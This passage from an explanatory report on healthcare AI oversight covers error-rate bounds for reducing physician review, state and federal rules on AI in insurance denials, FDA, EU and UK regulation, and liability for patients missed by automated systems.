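If the software makes an error in a share p of cases, the chance of no errors in n cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The convention is to rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate still allowed satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this rate is about 3/n.

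This assumes that physicians notice every error. If they notice only 60 percent, the limit becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n:

| Cases with no error found | Highest plausible error rate | The same, if reviewers notice 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% |

After 100 acne prescriptions without an error, the software could still be wrong for up to 3 patients in every 100, and after 500, for up to 6 in every 1,000. The same limit applies to the Boston study, where none of 100 chats was stopped but up to 3 percent of similar chats could still need stopping.

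Whether 3 percent is acceptable depends on what happens to those patients. The wrong acne cream may irritate someone's skin for a few weeks. But Doctronic's list also includes apixaban, a blood thinner that helps prevent strokes, and a mistake with it could kill. A service can also use the formula to work out how many cases to check before it reduces review. If it will accept no more than one serious error in 1,000, it needs 3,000 cases with no serious errors.

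The cases also have to include enough patients at risk. In the invented advice service, one contact in 100 is an emergency, so 500 contacts would include only about five. Software that recognised all five could still be missing up to 45 percent of emergencies. To show that the software misses fewer than 5 percent, reviewers would need to see it recognise about 60 emergencies in a row, which would take around 6,000 contacts. The count should start again after a major update, because the old cases tested different software.

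Agreement rates are less informative than a clean record. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations, and Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with doctors. Neither figure shows whether the disagreements were over matters of taste or dangerous drug interactions. Early in the renewal pilot, Doctronic rated its disagreements as no more than minor-to-moderate risk, which is more informative. Automation bias can also inflate agreement. A service could test for this by occasionally inserting a made-up case with a known error and counting how often physicians catch it.

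### Errors that happen after review shrinks

When physicians review only a sample, most errors reach the patient before anyone sees them. If they review 10 percent of prescriptions and five in a month are wrong, there is a 59 percent chance that they will see none of the five. The service then has to find out about harm in some other way.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Nolla Health must report any severe adverse event in the acne pilot within 24 hours, and such an event returns the pilot to full physician review. This is a good rule because it keeps a reduction in review from being permanent. But a company can report only the harm it hears about, and Doctronic's renewal agreement requires reports only of harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who faints from the wrong dose may go to a hospital where no one knows about Doctronic, and the company's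 record will not show the harm.

In the Boston study, by contrast, researchers checked each patient's medical record eight weeks after the appointment. A renewal service could do the same for a random sample of its patients, including those who did not get a prescription. That group may be large. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September. Many of the other requests may have gone to a doctor, as the safety rules intend, but some patients may have given up and stopped taking their medicine. A physician who checks only the prescriptions that the AI issued would miss those patients.

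## Who must review automated decisions by law, and who answers for a missed patient?

Utah set its review stages in written agreements with individual companies. Most hospitals and insurers instead follow general laws, whose requirements for reviewers vary widely. Some require only that a person takes part in the decision. Others also require that person to be competent, to have time for the case, or to have the power to change the result. A doctor who signs off insurance denials in batches meets the requirement to take part and perhaps the requirement to be competent.

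### Refusing to pay for care

American states have concentrated on insurers. California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), only a licensed clinician who is competent in the clinical issues may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and that clinician must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", including software that follows simple rules, and applies to reviews both before and after treatment. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care, but the ban does not mention approvals.

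The law sets no minimum time for the review, only maximums, generally five business days, or 72 hours when the patient faces a serious threat. If two doctors work 40 hours a week each and review 600 proposed denials between them, they have eight minutes a case. If the number of cases doubles and the insurer hires no more doctors, they have four minutes a case and the same deadline. A regulator could still argue that nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, the average review time that reporters found at Cigna, but would need the insurer's records to prove it.

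Other states vary in how much they require. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI output as the sole basis for a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer might try to meet that rule with one click from a doctor. Arizona goes further by requiring an "individual review" in which a physician uses "independent medical judgment", Fox News reports. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used such tools in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. Those reports could eventually show whether denials rise where software is involved.

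Seven more states passed laws in 2026. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), the laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama take effect by December 2026, those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah on 1 January 2027, and the one in Illinois a year later. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to pre-empt most state AI laws, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and states have continued to legislate.

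State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, an arrangement that covers most Americans with insurance through work. They mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans either, which follow federal rules. Since 2024, those rules have required a physician or other professional with relevant expertise to review any refusal to cover care on medical grounds before the plan issues it. CMS, the Medicare agency, explained in February 2024 that plans may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient's records. A plan therefore can't stop paying on day 17 just because an algorithm predicts that similar patients go home after 17 days. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in these plans in late 2024, but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

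### Can the doctor check the software's reasons?

The FDA, by contrast, regulates software that counts as a medical device, and software can fall outside that category if a clinician can check it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device law, provided that it does not analyse medical images or certain signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The software must also work with medical information, advise a health professional, and let that professional "independently review the basis" for its advice, so that they need not rely primarily on it (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

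For this last condition, the FDA recommends that the software include a plain-language description of how its developers built and validated it, according to the National Law Review. It should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. The agency also considers how urgent the decision is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that software for time-critical decisions may not meet the condition, and that the FDA has not defined "time-critical".

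Suppose one hypothetical program suggests a different diabetes medicine, displays the guideline it used, and notes that the patient's last kidney test is two years old. The doctor has the rest of the appointment to check the suggestion, so the program could well be exempt. A second hypothetical program shows a sepsis score of 14 and calls for action within minutes. A nurse at the bedside cannot work out how the program reached that score, so it is probably a device.

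The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026, relaxed one requirement. Earlier guidance required exempt software to offer a list of options. Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will now not enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Padding the list doesn't help a doctor who has only one good option, but a single recommendation also gives a tired doctor less to compare.

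The test is whether a clinician could check the advice, and it doesn't require a hospital to make sure that anyone does. Most of the physicians in Biro's study missed errors they had the means to find.

Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption, because no health professional receives the advice. The FDA says its existing digital health policies still apply to patient software that counts as a device. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

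Scheduling software usually falls outside device law. The 2016 act separately exempts administrative software, such as programs for appointment schedules, claims processing and decisions about eligibility for benefits. A list of patients whom clerks need to rebook, like the one that failed in Columbus, looks administrative even though a patient's safety may depend on it. As a result, device regulators do not examine much of the software that loses track of patients. Congress had a fair reason for the exemption, since regulating every hospital calendar like a scanner would make even small repairs slow and expensive.

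### The European rules that have not started

The European Union's AI Act describes the reviewer's position more fully than the American laws do. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could include time, but the article doesn't specify how much.

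The Act does not require a person to approve each output in healthcare, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and step in when needed. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training.

Whether these duties apply depends on what the software is for. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* classify some of the uses described earlier:

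| Intended use of the AI system | High-risk on the emergency and benefits list? |
|---|---|
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Yes |
| Classifying emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Prioritising home care | Yes |
| Scheduling medical appointments | No |
| Handling health insurance claims | No |

AI medical devices are also high-risk if an outside body must assess them. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this covers the vast majority of them, though it may not cover some in the lowest-risk class.

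A company cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were still a draft when the Commission presented them in May, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even a final version will not bind the courts. Software must also qualify as AI to be high-risk, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Dartford's six-month closing rule would therefore fall outside the high-risk category both because it is a scheduling tool and because it only applies a rule written by people.

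None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore install triage software in November 2027 and run it for years without having to meet these duties. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that only one had appeared by October 2026.

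The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, already applies to automated decisions, whether they are made by AI or by plain rules. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions to this right are narrower for health data. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

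European data protection authorities have said that token human review does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human involvement in deactivating some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. A hospital whose staff always follow a score might likewise face the argument that its decisions are automated. But someone has to raise that argument, and a patient who was never told that their referral was closed doesn't know there was a decision to contest.

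### Britain leaves the review to the hospital

In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose is a medical device under regulations from 2002. That includes most triage software, since it uses a patient's symptoms to recommend care. Much stand-alone medical software falls into the lowest-risk class, and its makers can declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the regulations, says in guidance that appointment-booking software is unlikely to be a device if its function is purely administrative.

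Device law mainly binds the manufacturer. Hospitals have duties under other rules, including the NHS safety standard that requires them to assess the risks of software they install. Regulations from 2014 also require English care providers to assess and reduce risks to patients, and to deploy "sufficient numbers" of competent staff. These duties hold whether or not the software is a device, so they would apply to Dartford's closing rule. But they don't explicitly require a person to review any automated decision.

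In British data protection law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions in general but kept tighter ones for significant decisions that use health data. Under the Act, a decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

| Law | Must a person take part? | Competence | Time | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Yes, in every medical denial | Required | No minimum | The clinician decides |
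| Medicare Advantage | Yes, before a medical denial | Required | No minimum | Implied |
| FDA decision support test | Assumes a clinician | Assumed | Urgency counts | Assumed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Oversight, not approval of each case | Required | "Support" | Required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | In official guidance | No minimum | In official guidance |
| English care regulations | Not specified | Required of staff | Enough staff | Not specified |

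The laws are weakest in the time column, perhaps because legislators would struggle to choose a number of minutes. Ten minutes is more than a duplicate claim needs but not enough to review a disputed nursing home stay. A regulator could instead require insurers and hospitals to log how long each review takes, which would at least expose a doctor who approves hundreds of denials an hour.

### Who pays

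Suppose the woman with blood in her urine had bladder cancer that grew while her referral was closed. In England she would probably sue the hospital trust, which is normally responsible for its employees' negligence. The trust could not easily defend itself by saying that a clerk or a computer dealt with her instead of a doctor.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). Michael Darnley went to an emergency department with a head injury. A receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. The court held that the trust had a duty not to give misleading information about waiting times, whoever gave it. The same reasoning could well apply to a wrong waiting time on a hospital's website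 or chatbot.

A patient who sues a hospital must prove that its mistake probably caused the harm, as well as that it made one. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a lump that was cancer, and the delay cut the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42 to 25 percent. The patient lost in the House of Lords because he would probably have died of the disease even without the delay. If a software fault did the same to 1,000 patients like him, about 170 more would die, and none of the 1,000 could recover damages for the lost chance. Many American states allow claims for a lost chance. In England, the fear of being sued gives hospitals little reason to look for lost patients whose outlook was already poor.

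Vendors are harder to sue. Their contracts often make the customer responsible for clinical decisions, and they can argue that a doctor should have noticed the error. That argument does not always succeed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a US appeals court revived a family's claim that a confusing ordering screen had led doctors to believe they had ordered care correctly, when the software had not scheduled it as they intended. The court did not decide whether the product was defective.

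The largest payments may go to the government rather than to patients. In 2017 the EHR company eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle US government claims that it had obtained certification for its software dishonestly. The government alleged, among other faults, that the software did not reliably record orders for diagnostic imaging. The company admitted no wrongdoing. A member of staff had again noticed the problem, this time a technician who had worked on installing the software and who brought the original complaint.

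A new European product liability directive will soon make claims against vendors easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will still have to find out that software was involved, but if they can show that a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective.

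Liability can also change how clinicians treat a warning. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When the radiologist had worked without AI, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when AI had flagged the bleed. When AI had missed it too, 50 percent did, a difference from the no-AI case that could be due to chance. A doctor worried about lawsuits therefore has a strong reason to follow up alerts but no extra reason to look hard at patients the AI hasn't flagged.

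### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a system's failure tends to fall on the person closest to it, even if they had little control. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

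One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and early accounts blamed the operators. Their panel light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The VA's new EHR had much the same flaw, because it displayed undelivered orders as successful, and the department's deputy secretary also blamed the people entering the data.

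Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician in Leicester, England, in 2011 when six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis under her care. The hospital's computer system had failed that day. The results of blood tests she ordered at about 10:45 a.m. did not reach her until about 4:15 p.m., and the system that highlighted abnormal results was not working. Prosecutors charged her and two nurses but not the hospital, and in 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. She was struck off the medical register in 2018, but the Court of Appeal restored her to it later that year.

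Elish's argument fits the fact that individuals faced the criminal charges. But the prosecution also relied on serious clinical errors, including a failure to act on early results that showed how ill the boy was, and the conviction stood. A broken alert can explain why a doctor learned something late without excusing what she did with the information she had.

The opposing view is that nobody will check unless someone is answerable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with volunteers who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than those accountable for something else or for nothing. The volunteers were students rather than clinicians, but England's missed screening invitations are consistent with this view, since no organisation took responsibility for the unfinished registrations.

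Under California law, a written denial sent to a doctor must include the name of the professional responsible and a direct telephone number, so the doctor can ask that person for their reasons. The state can also fine the insurer, so the reviewer does not have to take all the blame.

It seems fair to hold people accountable only to the extent that they could have prevented the harm. A booking clerk responsible for an exception queue can reasonably answer for an item she ignored for a month, but not for one the software never sent her, or for the 800 that arrived in the week her deputy was ill. If the hospital records her workload and what she could see on the screen, an investigator can tell which of these happened.
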